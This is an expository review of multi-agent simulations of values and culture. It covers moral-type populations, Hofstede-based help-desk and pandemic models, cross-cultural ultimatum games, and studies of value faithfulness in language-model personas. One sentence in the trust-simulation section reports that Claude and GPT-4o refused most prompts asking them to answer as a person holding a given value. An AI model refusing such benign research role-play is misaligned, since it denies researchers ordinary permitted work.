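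Their experiment doesn't show that the mixture itself was responsible. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, but the researchers trained no uniform population at 75° for comparison. Those agents may have done better because they wanted some reward for themselves. At 45°, the only average at which the researchers trained both kinds of population, mixing made little difference to total rewards. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of orientations went with slightly higher typical earnings in the apple patches when the average was high. It had no clear effect in the river game.

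In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) mixed agents with more sharply different motives. There were nine types: one selfish, four prosocial and the four antisocial opposites of those. Each population of 16 had eight agents of one type and one of every other type. In each round, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma.

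Cooperation reached about 70% when the majority was utilitarian or kind, but only 60% when the majority was deontological, even though deontological agents almost always cooperated themselves. This was because of how they chose partners. They were penalized only for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, so their safest choice was a partner who had just defected. They therefore learned to choose the most aggressive members of the population, who then exploited them, and they earned less from the game than any other type.

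In a population with eight equality-seekers, the lone selfish agent learned to cooperate almost 40% of the time, compared with about 10% or less by the end in the other populations. This was surprising because selfish agents and equality-seekers had always ended up defecting when paired with each other in the earlier fixed-pair experiments. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the selfish agent was responding to the equality-seekers, who cooperated at about the same rate. But the equality-seekers reached equal results as often through mutual defection as through mutual cooperation.

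Which type does best can also depend on what agents know about one another. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation with eight language-model agents, two of each of four moral types. When resources were plentiful and agents could see one another's types, those that cared mainly about relatives survived in six of eight runs, and those that cared about everyone survived in four. When types were hidden, the agents that cared about everyone survived in all four runs, and those that cared mainly about relatives survived in two. The agents that cared about everyone cooperated with anybody, so they couldn't mistake an ally for an enemy. There were too few runs to put much weight on the exact rates.

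Differences other than values can also change how a population behaves. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents that all learned at the same speed ended up always defecting. When their learning speeds varied, they settled on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat and cooperated at a high rate. An experiment on values therefore needs to keep other differences between agents constant, including how fast they learn.

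### Whether variety helps a group

These experiments compare particular mixtures of values. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the broader claim that groups do better when their members' values differ. They used groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents running the same language model. Each agent worked out its own values from a personal story it was given about resolving an ethical dilemma. The agents talked freely for 25 rounds, and then each proposed two rules for the community.

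Groups with a balanced mix of values scored higher than groups that shared one outlook, and groups with no assigned values scored lowest. The score combined conversation depth, the quality of proposed rules and the group's resilience on safety. Almost 90% of the rules from agents without assigned values stressed harmony and consensus. About 80% of the rules from agents with assigned values did, and another 16% concerned individual rights and fair procedures.

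The comparison with agents that had no values is weak evidence that diversity helps, because the agents with values also had richer stories to talk about. Comparing balanced groups with like-minded ones is fairer, but a score for interesting conversation doesn't show that a group can solve a problem or survive a shortage. Huang and colleagues say that extreme diversity causes instability, but the results they describe keep improving up to the most diverse groups.

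In diverse populations, agents with a single value mostly talked to others like themselves, forming tight clusters with few links between them. When each agent held two neighbouring values from Schwartz's circle, the clusters shared more interests and had more links to one another. Two populations with the same range of values can therefore differ in how easily ideas pass between their members.

It may be harder to keep a group diverse than to make it diverse in the first place. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents national identities from five countries and measured how far apart their answers to 223 survey questions were. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical answers of people in those countries were 44 points apart on average. The most diverse group of agents running a single model reached 36, and some of that was random variation. Combining different models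 helped only a little.

The agents also became more alike once they saw one another's answers, and further rounds did not restore the lost diversity. In an exercise on dividing a public budget, Xu and colleagues found that more diverse groups covered a wider range of priorities. *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025) argues for letting agents share information but decide separately, because the remaining disagreement can help a group explore new strategies when conditions change. Neither result means that more variety is always better, since a town with a failing bridge, for example, might do well to spend most of its budget on the bridge.

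## How cultural differences between agents reach the collective level

Xu and colleagues gave their agents national identities to make a group's answers more varied. Culture also affects how people interact. People who share a culture tend to agree on who should give orders, how to refuse a request and what offer is fair, and they can have trouble dealing with people who have different expectations.

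### Weights, readings and practices

A modeller can build cultural differences into agents in three ways. Agents from two cultures may hold the same values but weight them differently, as Ana and Ben did with wealth and fairness. They may give a value the same weight but disagree about which actions promote it. Or they may agree on both but follow different practices, such as how they greet a superior or where they raise a complaint. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* describes two large research projects that found that national cultures differ mostly in values, while organisational cultures differ mostly in practices.

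These differences can produce the same visible behavior. Suppose nobody at a branch office contradicts the manager in meetings. The staff may care more about obedience than honesty. They may value honesty but take it to mean only admitting their own mistakes. Or they may wait until lunch to tell the manager they disagree. A campaign to make them care more about honesty would help only in the first case.

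Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of two people who interpret the same value differently. One defends a polluting factory because its jobs and prosperity benefit the community, while the other opposes it because its pollution harms the community. Both appeal to what Schwartz calls self-transcendence, so a model that recorded only how much weight each person gives to a value would treat them as identical.

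These two agents would disagree more about the factory if they both cared more about the community's welfare. Suppose each gives that value a weight of w. One scores the factory at +1 on it and the other at −1, and both think the factory makes no difference to anything else. Their totals are then +w and −w, so the gap between them is 0.6 when w is 0.3 and 1.6 when w is 0.8.

### Whether disagreement calls for many agents

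Tzeng and Dignum argue that researchers should treat aligning AI systems with human values as a multi-agent problem. People's values differ and often conflict, so a system aligned with one person may serve others badly. Research on multi-agent systems already covers negotiation and reasoning about other agents' values. In their city-planning example, developers, advocacy groups and residents explain what they need, discuss a draft plan and negotiate changes before the planner revises it.

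Disagreement alone doesn't show that a model needs separate agents. A planner could record every resident's weights and groundings and calculate a compromise without simulating any negotiation. That model would need several value systems but only one decision-maker. Separate agents become necessary when the result depends on how people respond to one another, for example if a developer drops a project after residents object, or if two groups trade concessions that neither would have volunteered. This is true of the city plan, but not of the factory example unless the two people act on their disagreement.

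Modelling many agents also leaves open who should decide. Tzeng and Dignum acknowledge that combining people's values is a normative problem as well as a technical one. Multi-agent systems are also not culturally neutral. They describe a system, designed for an individualist society, whose agents each pursue their own benefit and rely on the rules of interaction to produce a good overall result. People in a more collectivist society might find its solutions unacceptable and resist using it. Tzeng and Dignum report no experiments, so the case for their approach depends on whether interaction between agents changes outcomes in ways that one could not predict from a list of the agents' values.

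### How researchers score national cultures

Many simulations of culture use countries' scores on cultural dimensions developed by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. He compared countries' average answers to survey questions and looked for answers that varied together from country to country. According to Social Science Space, his first four dimensions came from surveys of workers at IBM, his former employer, and he added two more with other scholars. The scores run roughly from 0 to 100, according to Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*.

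*How Culture Influences Individual Behavior During a Pandemic* (Kreulen, de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) uses scores for 65 countries and regions. The table gives the highest and lowest on each dimension.

| Dimension | A high score means | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept that power is unequal and leaders decide | Malaysia and Slovakia, 104 | Austria, 11 |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and express themselves freely | United States, 91 | Venezuela, 12 |
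| Masculinity | People prefer assertiveness and competition to modesty and consensus | Slovakia, 110 | Sweden, 5 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People rely on strict rules and distrust the unfamiliar | Greece, 112 | Singapore, 8 |
| Long-term orientation | People plan for the future more than they follow tradition | South Korea, 100 | West Africa, 9 |
| Indulgence | People freely enjoy life and have fun | Venezuela, 100 | Pakistan, 0 |

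Researchers sometimes revise these scores. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the United States' individualism score fell significantly after an update based on a newer study. A simulation that uses older scores may therefore group countries differently from one that uses the current scores.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places dozens of societies on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional societies, according to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. The other axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put more weight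 on personal freedom and quality of life. Researchers calculate the positions using factor analysis, which summarises many related answers with a few scores. The two axes capture more than 70% of the variation between countries in ten survey indicators.

### A simulated help desk

Vanhée and Dignum (2018) used two of Hofstede's dimensions to study how culture affects an organisation. They modelled an IT help desk with one leader and ten subordinates. Clients send in tasks with deadlines, the leader assigns them, and each subordinate works through a queue. The collective outcome is the share of tasks the staff finish on time.

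Culture determines the agents' values. High power distance promotes obedience and social order, and low power distance promotes freedom and self-direction. High masculinity promotes achievement and ambition, and low masculinity promotes helpfulness and harmony. Two levels of each dimension make four cultures. Agents first rule out choices that are bound to fail, such as accepting a task that nobody could finish in time. Their values then settle the decisions that remain:

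| Decision | How culture settles it |
|---|---|
| How does the leader assign tasks? | With high power distance, the leader checks one person's workload and assigns one task per round. With low power distance, the leader assigns two tasks without checking. |
| Does the leader give tasks to people who are already busy? | Yes with high masculinity. With low masculinity, the leader waits until somebody is free. |
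| Does a busy subordinate accept another task? | With high power distance, yes. With low power distance, yes if masculinity is high and no if it is low. |

Vanhée and Dignum ran each combination 100 times with three kinds of work. When simple tasks arrived steadily, organisations with high power distance did better. One task arrived per round and took about ten rounds of work, so the ten subordinates had no time to spare. The leader could check workloads and still assign tasks as fast as they came in, and nobody turned down a task they could finish.

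When tasks came in bursts, organisations with low power distance did better. Suppose 20 tasks arrive at once, each takes five rounds, and all are due in 15 rounds, so work on each must begin by about the tenth round. By then, a leader who checks workloads has assigned about ten tasks, while one who doesn't has assigned all 20. High masculinity helped with both bursts and steady work, because people who took on tasks early spent less time idle.

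Taking on tasks early was a disadvantage when some turned out to be harder than they looked. A complex task took 30 extra rounds. The client extended that task's deadline but not the deadlines of the tasks queued behind it, so an ambitious subordinate with three tasks could lose two of them. Organisations with low masculinity therefore did better, especially if they also had low power distance. Among high-masculinity organisations, those with high power distance did better than those with low power distance, contrary to Hofstede's account. Vanhée and Dignum attribute this to a simplification that makes leaders in these cultures take too many risks.

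They also changed how much freedom the organisation gave its members. Culture made no visible difference in a bureaucratic version, where leaders had to assign tasks in rotation and subordinates had to accept them. It made more difference than in the original when subordinates could split and share tasks. The bureaucratic result follows almost directly from the rules, which leave agents hardly any decisions that their values could affect. It is still a useful warning that two real offices with strict procedures might perform equally well even if their staff had very different values.

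Vanhée and Dignum used Hofstede's work to write their agents' decision rules, and they also checked their results against his description of organisations. Most of the results matched, which shows that agents built on his claims about individuals can produce the outcomes he describes. It doesn't show that real help desks work this way. Vanhée and Dignum don't claim strong validation, and they recommend testing the model on real cases.

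### Patterns of interaction

Hofstede's research links culture to individual decisions and to collective outcomes, but it doesn't explain how one leads to the other. Vanhée and Dignum argue that the missing step is a *pattern of interaction*, a recurring way in which agents fit their decisions together. In their help desk, the most important pattern concerns who keeps track of each subordinate's workload:

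| | Subordinates expect orders | Subordinates expect proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader checks workloads** | The leader keeps track | Both keep track |
| **Leader assigns tasks quickly** | Nobody keeps track | Subordinates keep track |

When a leader and subordinates share a culture, either the leader or the subordinates do the job, but not both. Vanhée and Dignum compare this to a game with several Nash equilibria, in which a shared culture leads everyone to choose the same one. Both patterns succeed, but central control suits steady, simple work, while distributed control copes better with bursts of work.

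Mixed organisations fall into the other two patterns. A leader from a culture with high power distance carefully picks a subordinate and expects obedience, but a busy subordinate from a culture with low power distance treats the order as a suggestion and refuses. When the cultures are reversed, the leader assigns tasks without checking, expecting subordinates to speak up, and the subordinates accept, assuming the leader has checked.

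Vanhée and Dignum compared both mixtures with both uniform cultures for each kind of work, keeping masculinity low throughout. In five of the six comparisons, the mixed organisation did worse than either uniform one. If performance followed the average of the members' values, it would have fallen between the two. This supports Tzeng and Dignum's position better than disagreement alone would, because the failures come from how the agents' decisions combine.

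In the remaining comparison, quick leaders and obedient subordinates handled bursts of work very well, because speed mattered more than accuracy. So mixing cultures isn't always harmful, even in this model. It may also be less harmful than these comparisons suggest, because Vanhée and Dignum chose to present the combinations that showed cultural conflict most clearly.

Differences in masculinity caused other problems. In organisations with low power distance, ambitious subordinates accepted task after task while harmony-minded colleagues sat idle. In those with high power distance, an ambitious leader could order harmony-minded subordinates to take on several tasks in a row. Vanhée and Dignum suggest the subordinates might see this as abusive. This problem would not arise if everyone in the organisation held the leader's values, or if everyone held the subordinates'.

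The evidence for patterns as a separate step is less clear. In the bureaucratic version, imposing one pattern on everyone removed the effect of culture, which seems to support the idea. But the rules imposed that pattern by taking away individual decisions, so either change could explain the result. The researchers also identified the patterns by watching runs of the simulation. A stronger test would measure how centralised each run was and check whether that predicted performance better than the agents' values did.

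### From culture scores to infections

Kreulen and colleagues built on Vanhée and Dignum's work to explore why the same public health measures might work better in some cultures than others. Their simulated city has about 1,000 residents, who choose an activity four times a day. Once enough residents are infected, the government tells them to work from home, keep their distance, stay in if anyone in the household has symptoms, and avoid non-essential trips. Residents can disobey any of these rules.

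The researchers grouped the 65 countries and regions into five blocs, each made up of countries and regions with similar scores. They converted each bloc's scores into average levels of Schwartz's values. A higher individualism score, for instance, raises the average for self-direction, and a higher uncertainty avoidance score raises the average for security. They then drew each resident's values from a bell curve around the bloc's averages.

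Values in turn determine how much priority residents give to eight psychological needs. Self-direction and achievement raise the need for autonomy, while conformity, tradition and security raise the need to comply with authority. Physical needs such as food and sleep have the same priority for everyone. Each need has a water tank like those in the fishing village, but with a different formula for urgency:

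```
urgency = priority × (1 − satisfaction)
```

Satisfaction runs from 0, an empty tank, to 1, a full one. Suppose one resident gives autonomy a priority of 0.15 and another gives it 0.05. When the first resident's tank has fallen to 0.4, that resident's need for autonomy has an urgency of 0.09. The second resident's urgency cannot exceed 0.05, however long the restrictions last. Residents choose the activity they expect to best satisfy their urgent needs, so the first is more likely to go out.

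The table shows three of the six scores for each bloc. Kreulen and colleagues ran each bloc 150 times and stress that the blocs are hypothetical cultures that don't correspond to any particular country.

| Bloc | Includes | Power distance | Individualism | Uncertainty avoidance | Total infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | United States, Netherlands, Sweden | 32 | 78 | 43 | Highest |
| B | China, India, Vietnam | 83 | 28 | 38 | Between |
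| C | Brazil, Russia, Turkey | 67 | 35 | 84 | Among the lowest |
| D | Mexico, Colombia, Venezuela | 70 | 18 | 74 | Among the lowest |
| E | Germany, Japan, France | 47 | 59 | 74 | Between |

Residents of bloc A hardly changed how often they met others when the government enforced its measures. While the rules were in force, about one in five of the bloc's residents who infected somebody was breaking at least one rule. In blocs C and D, nobody who infected another resident was breaking the rules on both distancing and isolation. These figures cover only residents who passed on the virus, so they don't measure how many people in the whole population broke the rules. In every bloc, most residents who infected others were following the rules, and many of them probably infected people they lived with.

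Autonomy and the need to belong were the main motives for breaking both kinds of rule. The need for conformity, which residents satisfy by doing what their friends, family and colleagues did the day before, encouraged some residents in blocs C, D and E to ignore distancing because the people around them were ignoring it. In most blocs where residents broke both kinds of rule, they lost satisfaction by going against their peers. In bloc A they didn't, which suggests that rule-breaking was more socially accepted there. A population that cares about fitting in may therefore comply well or badly, depending on what its members see others do.

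Kreulen and colleagues conclude that individualist, egalitarian and feminine cultures had more infections, while collectivist, hierarchical and masculine ones had fewer. The claim about masculinity seems inconsistent with their own scores. Blocs A and C had similar masculinity scores (40 and 43), yet one had the most infections and the other was among those with the fewest. Hierarchy doesn't explain the order either, since bloc B had the highest power distance but not the fewest infections. Because the blocs differ on all six dimensions, the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Changing one score at a time would give a clearer answer.

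The researchers present their model as an illustration of how cultural differences might arise, not as an explanation or a prediction. They based the links from culture to values to needs on theory, and adjusted the rewards for each activity until the residents' behaviour looked natural. The simulation can therefore show that such cultural differences are enough to change the course of an epidemic, but not that they did so during the COVID-19 pandemic.

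### Ultimatum games in fifteen societies

Experiments with real people avoid building the expected cultural differences into the agents. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports ultimatum games played in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous, each pair played once, and the stakes were worth at least a day's wages. The average offer varied between societies, from about a quarter of the money to more than half. In industrialised societies, average offers usually fall between 40% and 50%.

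The table shows nine of the societies. Henrich and colleagues ranked each by how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating outside the family, and by how much people take part in markets. Higher numbers mean more of each.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Cooperation | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 | 1 | 2 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 | 4.5 |
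| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Torguud, Mongolia | 35% | 1 of 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Achuar, Ecuador | 43% | 2 of 15 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 | 2 | 9.25 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 6 | 5 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not comparable | 7 | 9 |

(In Lamalera, the responders saw offers that the researcher had made up.)

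Societies that ranked higher on market exchange and rewards for cooperation generally made higher offers. The whale hunters of Lamalera, who depend on large crews of people from different families, offered the most. Machiguenga families are almost entirely self-sufficient and offered among the least. But the two rankings don't explain some large differences. The Quichua and the Achuar have nearly the same ranks, and the same researcher ran their games, yet their average offers were 18 points apart.

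As in the help desk, the collective outcome depends on how the two sides' decisions combine. The Machiguenga made lower offers than the Hadza but lost only one payout in 21 to rejections, while the Hadza lost almost one in four. The Au and the Orma made similar offers, but the Au rejected about 27% and the Orma about 4%. The Au also rejected offers of more than half almost as often as low ones, possibly because people are wary of a large gift if they expect to have to repay it.

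A proposer may make a high offer because they value fairness or because they fear rejection. The researchers could separate these motives in three societies by also running the *dictator game*, in which the other player has to accept whatever the proposer gives. Average offers fell to 31% among the Orma, 32% among the Tsimane of Bolivia and 20% among the Hadza. These were still 60% to 86% of the same societies' ultimatum offers, so fear of rejection probably accounts for only part of the generosity.

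Henrich and colleagues report that the way people played often resembled everyday dealings in their society. This fits Vanhée and Dignum's suggestion that a culture's patterns of interaction recur in new situations. The resemblance may also reflect how the researchers explained the game. One of them introduced it to the Aché by comparing it to how they share the fat of hunted animals, which might have encouraged equal offers. But differences in method are unlikely to explain the results as a whole. One researcher used identical procedures and recorded average offers of 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles.

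### What a national average leaves out

Once Henrich and colleagues took group differences into account, a person's sex, age, education and relative wealth did not predict their offers. But group differences explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, and the rest was within groups. A person's society therefore only weakly predicts their offers, just as nationality only weakly predicts their values.

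Hofstede warned against using his scores to describe individuals. In *Hofstede and Migliore*, a 2011 exchange, he repeats that the dimensions are meaningless for this purpose, because the answers that define them don't vary together from person to person as they do from country to country. Drawing conclusions about individuals from relations between groups is called the *ecological fallacy*.

Country averages can mislead about individuals. Suppose three people in one country answer two survey questions with scores of 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1, and three people in another country answer with 4 and 6, 5 and 5, and 6 and 4. The first country averages 2 on both questions and the second averages 5 on both, so the country that scores higher on one question also scores higher on the other. Within each country, however, people who score higher on one question score lower on the other.

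In simulations, this mistake can produce stereotyped agents. If a modeller gives every French agent the French average, the agents will behave alike, and a reader may take their similarity for a finding when the modeller assumed it. The same can happen with language-model agents that receive a nationality in their instructions. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) calls descriptions of people or organisations based on national scores "invalid and misleading" and argues that they ignore other causes of behaviour. *Does Country Equate with Culture* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) questions treating countries and cultures as the same thing.

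Kreulen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They vary values within each bloc, but probably by too little. Self-direction in their model depends on individualism, on which blocs A and D differ by 60 points. Values within a bloc follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5. If the gap carries over directly, the two averages are eight standard deviations apart, and practically everyone in bloc A values self-direction more than anyone in bloc D. Later adjustments for age and for Schwartz's circle may narrow the gap. They suggest testing other distributions while keeping the differences between cultures fixed, but didn't do so in this study.

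Real populations overlap much more. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* reports scores on two dimensions for 44,000 people in 54 countries. The country averages closely matched the original national scores, but the scores of individuals from different countries overlapped widely. The study concludes that national scores can't be applied to individuals, but suggests that national culture still serves as a "codebook" for everyone in a country. For example, somebody who dislikes hierarchy may still know that colleagues will take a manager's suggestion as an order.

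Vanhée and Dignum's help desk model puts culture into the agents' values, but it would be easier to defend if culture shaped what agents expected of one another instead. The failures in mixed organisations would also occur if values varied within each culture and only these expectations differed between cultures. Modellers could then use national scores to set shared expectations without assuming that everyone in a country wants the same things.

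Modellers can also avoid using a single average for each nation. INSEAD Knowledge's *Five archetypes define national culture* describes an analysis of 90,350 people in 60 countries that represents each nation as a mixture of five types of value system. Drawing agents from such a mixture would keep minority value systems in the model, which can matter a great deal when a few people with low thresholds for joining in can start a riot. Wildman, Hodulik and Shults, in *The Role of Values in Pandemic Management*, use no national scores and let political values spread from agent to agent. In their simulation, these values influenced whether agents complied with health measures, so conflicts within a single country could affect the course of an epidemic.

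## How to tell whether values caused the outcome

To say that political values worsened a simulated epidemic, or that benevolence kept a simulated community alive, is to make a causal claim. It requires four things:

- The agents hold the values that the researchers assigned to them.
- Those values change what the agents do.
- The collective outcome changes when the values change and nothing else does.
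- Other explanations, such as chance, a programming error or the wording of the instructions, don't account for the change.

Researchers can assume that an agent holds its assigned values if those values are weights in a program, but not if the agent runs on a language model.

### One pattern from two sets of preferences

The outcome alone can't support a causal claim, because different values can produce the same pattern, as they did on Schelling's boards. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, simulated people who always want more neighbours from their own group and people who like an even mixture best. If x is the share of neighbours from a person's own group, the two kinds of people score a neighbourhood as follows:

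```
prefers own group:   x

prefers mixture:     2x              if x is below 1/2
                     1.75 − 1.5x     if x is 1/2 or more
```

People who prefer mixture give an evenly split neighbourhood the maximum score of 1. They give 0.25 to a neighbourhood made up entirely of their own group and 0 to one made up entirely of the other group.

Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods. East is 60% green and 40% blue, and West is the reverse. A green resident of West compares them:

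| | Staying in West | Moving to East |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers own group | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Prefers mixture | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Either kind of person moves east, and by the same reasoning blue residents of East move west. Each move makes the next more attractive, until the town is completely divided. The people who wanted a mixture now score only 0.25, but none will move back alone, because they would score 0.

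In the full simulations, both populations segregated when people rarely moved by mistake. With enough random movement, even people who preferred their own group ended up mixed. A map of the town is therefore not enough to tell what its residents wanted, but offering them a direct choice between a mixed neighbourhood and an all-green one would help. This matters for policy because, as *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms* (2015) points out, promoting tolerance can't improve integration if such models are right.

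### Whether agents express their assigned values

*Value faithfulness* is how well a simulated agent expresses the value system researchers assigned to it. *Value drift* is a later change in the values it expresses. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) measured both in about 4,000 conversations.

The 1,238 personas were based on real respondents to the World Values Survey from eight cultural regions. Each respondent's answers to ten questions determined whether the matching persona was low, medium or high on each of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. Each agent's instructions included these positions, a short biography and a randomly chosen communication style. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model.

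Agents from different cultural backgrounds met in pairs to discuss one of 15 topics related to their occupations, such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. Each agent had about six conversations and started each new one with a summary of the earlier ones. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then used the transcripts to rate each agent's values on two five-point scales.

Whether an agent counted as faithful depended on its first two conversations. Under the strict standard, an agent with traditional values had to come across as leaning traditional or strongly traditional. Under the lenient standard, it could also come across as "balanced".

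| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful at the start (strict) | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Faithful at the start (lenient) | 52.5% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Drifted later (strict) | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Drifted later (lenient) | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

By the strict standard, more than half of the agents failed to express their values from the start, with every model. Few changed afterwards, but an agent can behave consistently without ever expressing its values. The method may also understate drift, because the judge compared the first two conversations with the agent's whole history, which included those two, and gave both ratings in a single reply.

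A persuasive communication style was the strongest predictor of unfaithfulness, multiplying the odds by about 3.3 with Gemini and Gemma and by 5 with GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that telling an agent to persuade brings out general patterns of argument that override its assigned values. They assigned styles at random, so this result is better evidence of causation than the links they found with class or gender, which came with the personas.

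Atif and colleagues also ran 82 personas with their values but no demographic details. Strict faithfulness was 71% with GPT-4o, 68% with Gemini and 39% with Gemma, while drift remained below 9%. They conclude that demographic details can interfere with assigned values. But they chose the 82 personas to cover every combination of values and compared them with the full sample, so the two groups may have differed in their mix of values as well as their instructions. Running the same 82 personas with and without demographic details would isolate the effect of those details.

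### How the simulated population differed from the human one

At the start, 10.3% of the personas had traditional values and a focus on survival. By the end, the judge put 18.4% of GPT-4o agents, 37.2% of Gemini agents and 39.2% of Gemma agents in that group. The share with moderate positions on both axes fell from 19.8% to 13.0% for GPT-4o, 7.7% for Gemini and 6.6% for Gemma. Some rare combinations, such as secular values with a focus on survival, became more common, so the agents were not all converging on one outlook.

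Atif and colleagues attribute these distortions to repeated interaction, but the low drift rates they report suggest that most of the change happened in the first two conversations. The topics may also have contributed, since an agent discussing pensions or water shortages can sound concerned with economic security whatever its values. When agents were given no demographic details, the GPT-4o agents nearly kept their original distribution, but the share of Gemma agents that combined secular values with a focus on survival still rose from 2.4% to 18.3%.

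All these figures depend on the judge. Two people rated 40 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.41 against the human ratings, and GPT-5.2, the other candidate for judge, scored 0.10. Gemini agreed much more closely with one person (0.67) than with the other (0.35).

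Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate. If a judge misread three out of every ten faithful agents, a perfectly faithful population would score 70%. A judge that misread the same agents the same way every time would also find low faithfulness and little drift, which is the study's main pattern. Misreading can't easily explain why faithfulness fell so much among agents with a persuasive style, unless those agents are also harder to read.

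### Testing agents against a known human pattern

Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025), in *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust*, checked their agents' values before letting them interact. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer as a person who considers one value far more important than others. They varied whether the instructions addressed the agent as "you", whether they defined the value, and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. They tested every version in English and Japanese.

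Each agent read 40 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to itself. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score was

```
control = average rating of descriptions that match the assigned value
          − average rating of all the others
```

Gemini did best, reaching 0.82 in English and 0.70 in Japanese, averaged over Schwartz's ten values. Its Japanese scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on the wording. Claude refused most versions in both languages, and GPT-4o refused most of the Japanese ones.

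This check has two weaknesses. An agent that has just read that it values benevolence can easily recognise a description of a benevolent person, even if it doesn't act benevolently later. The score also favours caricatures, because an agent with benevolent values loses points for caring about universalism, even though the two values are adjacent on Schwartz's circle.

Psychologists have found that people tend to trust those who share their values, and the main experiment tested whether Gemini agents would do the same. Pairs of agents talked for ten turns about their hobbies or about choosing a home together, then rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5.

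| Values of the two agents | English, home | English, hobbies | Japanese, home | Japanese, hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| From the same wider group | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| From groups that are not opposed | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| From opposed groups | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

Trust generally rose with similarity, but in Japanese conversations about hobbies, agents with opposed values trusted each other slightly more than those in the row above. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the smaller differences in Japanese reflect a culture that emphasises harmony. A simpler explanation is that the Japanese instructions controlled the agents' values less well, so their values differed less.

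The simulation reproduced a well-known human pattern, but language models have probably learned about that pattern from their training texts, so this supports the simulation less than a failure would have counted against it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that assigned values affected trust, since the researchers varied the values while keeping the model, topic and procedure the same. But each agent had only one assigned value, so the results don't show how agents trade off one value against another.

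### Training agents on human behaviour

Agents with a dominant value can be too consistent. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to play a computer specialist who was tired after a long day and had eaten badly. The agent could go to the gym, eat again, sleep or meet friends at a bar. With self-direction set to 0.9 and hedonism to 0.5 or lower, it almost always chose the gym. With hedonism at 0.6, it still did so 93% of the time.

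The architecture divides the decision between two models. The first learns from records of what people did and proposes several actions. The second, called a verifier, learns from human examples that each include a situation, a person's values and the resulting action. It scores each proposal, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Using a separate verifier keeps the scoring from simply favoring actions the first model already tends to propose.

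Zhang and colleagues used 1.1 million records from 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, and tested the system on users whose records were not in its training data. The table compares the system with GPT-4o-mini agents told to reason about their values four times, and with the same trained model without the verifier.

| | Prompted to reason | Trained, no verifier | Trained, with verifier |
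|---|---|---|---|
| Correct star rating on Yelp | 42% | 43% | 47% |
| Correct sentiment of a Yelp review | 38% | 33% | 36% |
| Correct sentiment of a Reddit comment | 31% | 52% | 53% |
| Correct type of place visited next | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Spread of values compared with people | −41% | +28% | +1% |

The full system did best on everything here except the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The last two columns use the same underlying model, so comparing them is the fairest way to estimate what the verifier adds. The verifier helped most with predicting where people would go next and with matching the spread of human values.

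Asking agents to reason more made the population less diverse. The average spread of values fell from 107% of the human level without extra rounds of reasoning to 51% after eight rounds. Averages can hide large errors on individual values, however. Ordinary role-playing agents had 110% of the human spread on average, but 251% for achievement and 36% for power. The full system's near-perfect average therefore doesn't prove that it matched people on each value. Zhang and colleagues also tested agents one at a time, so groups of more realistic agents may still behave unrealistically.

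### Changing the values and nothing else

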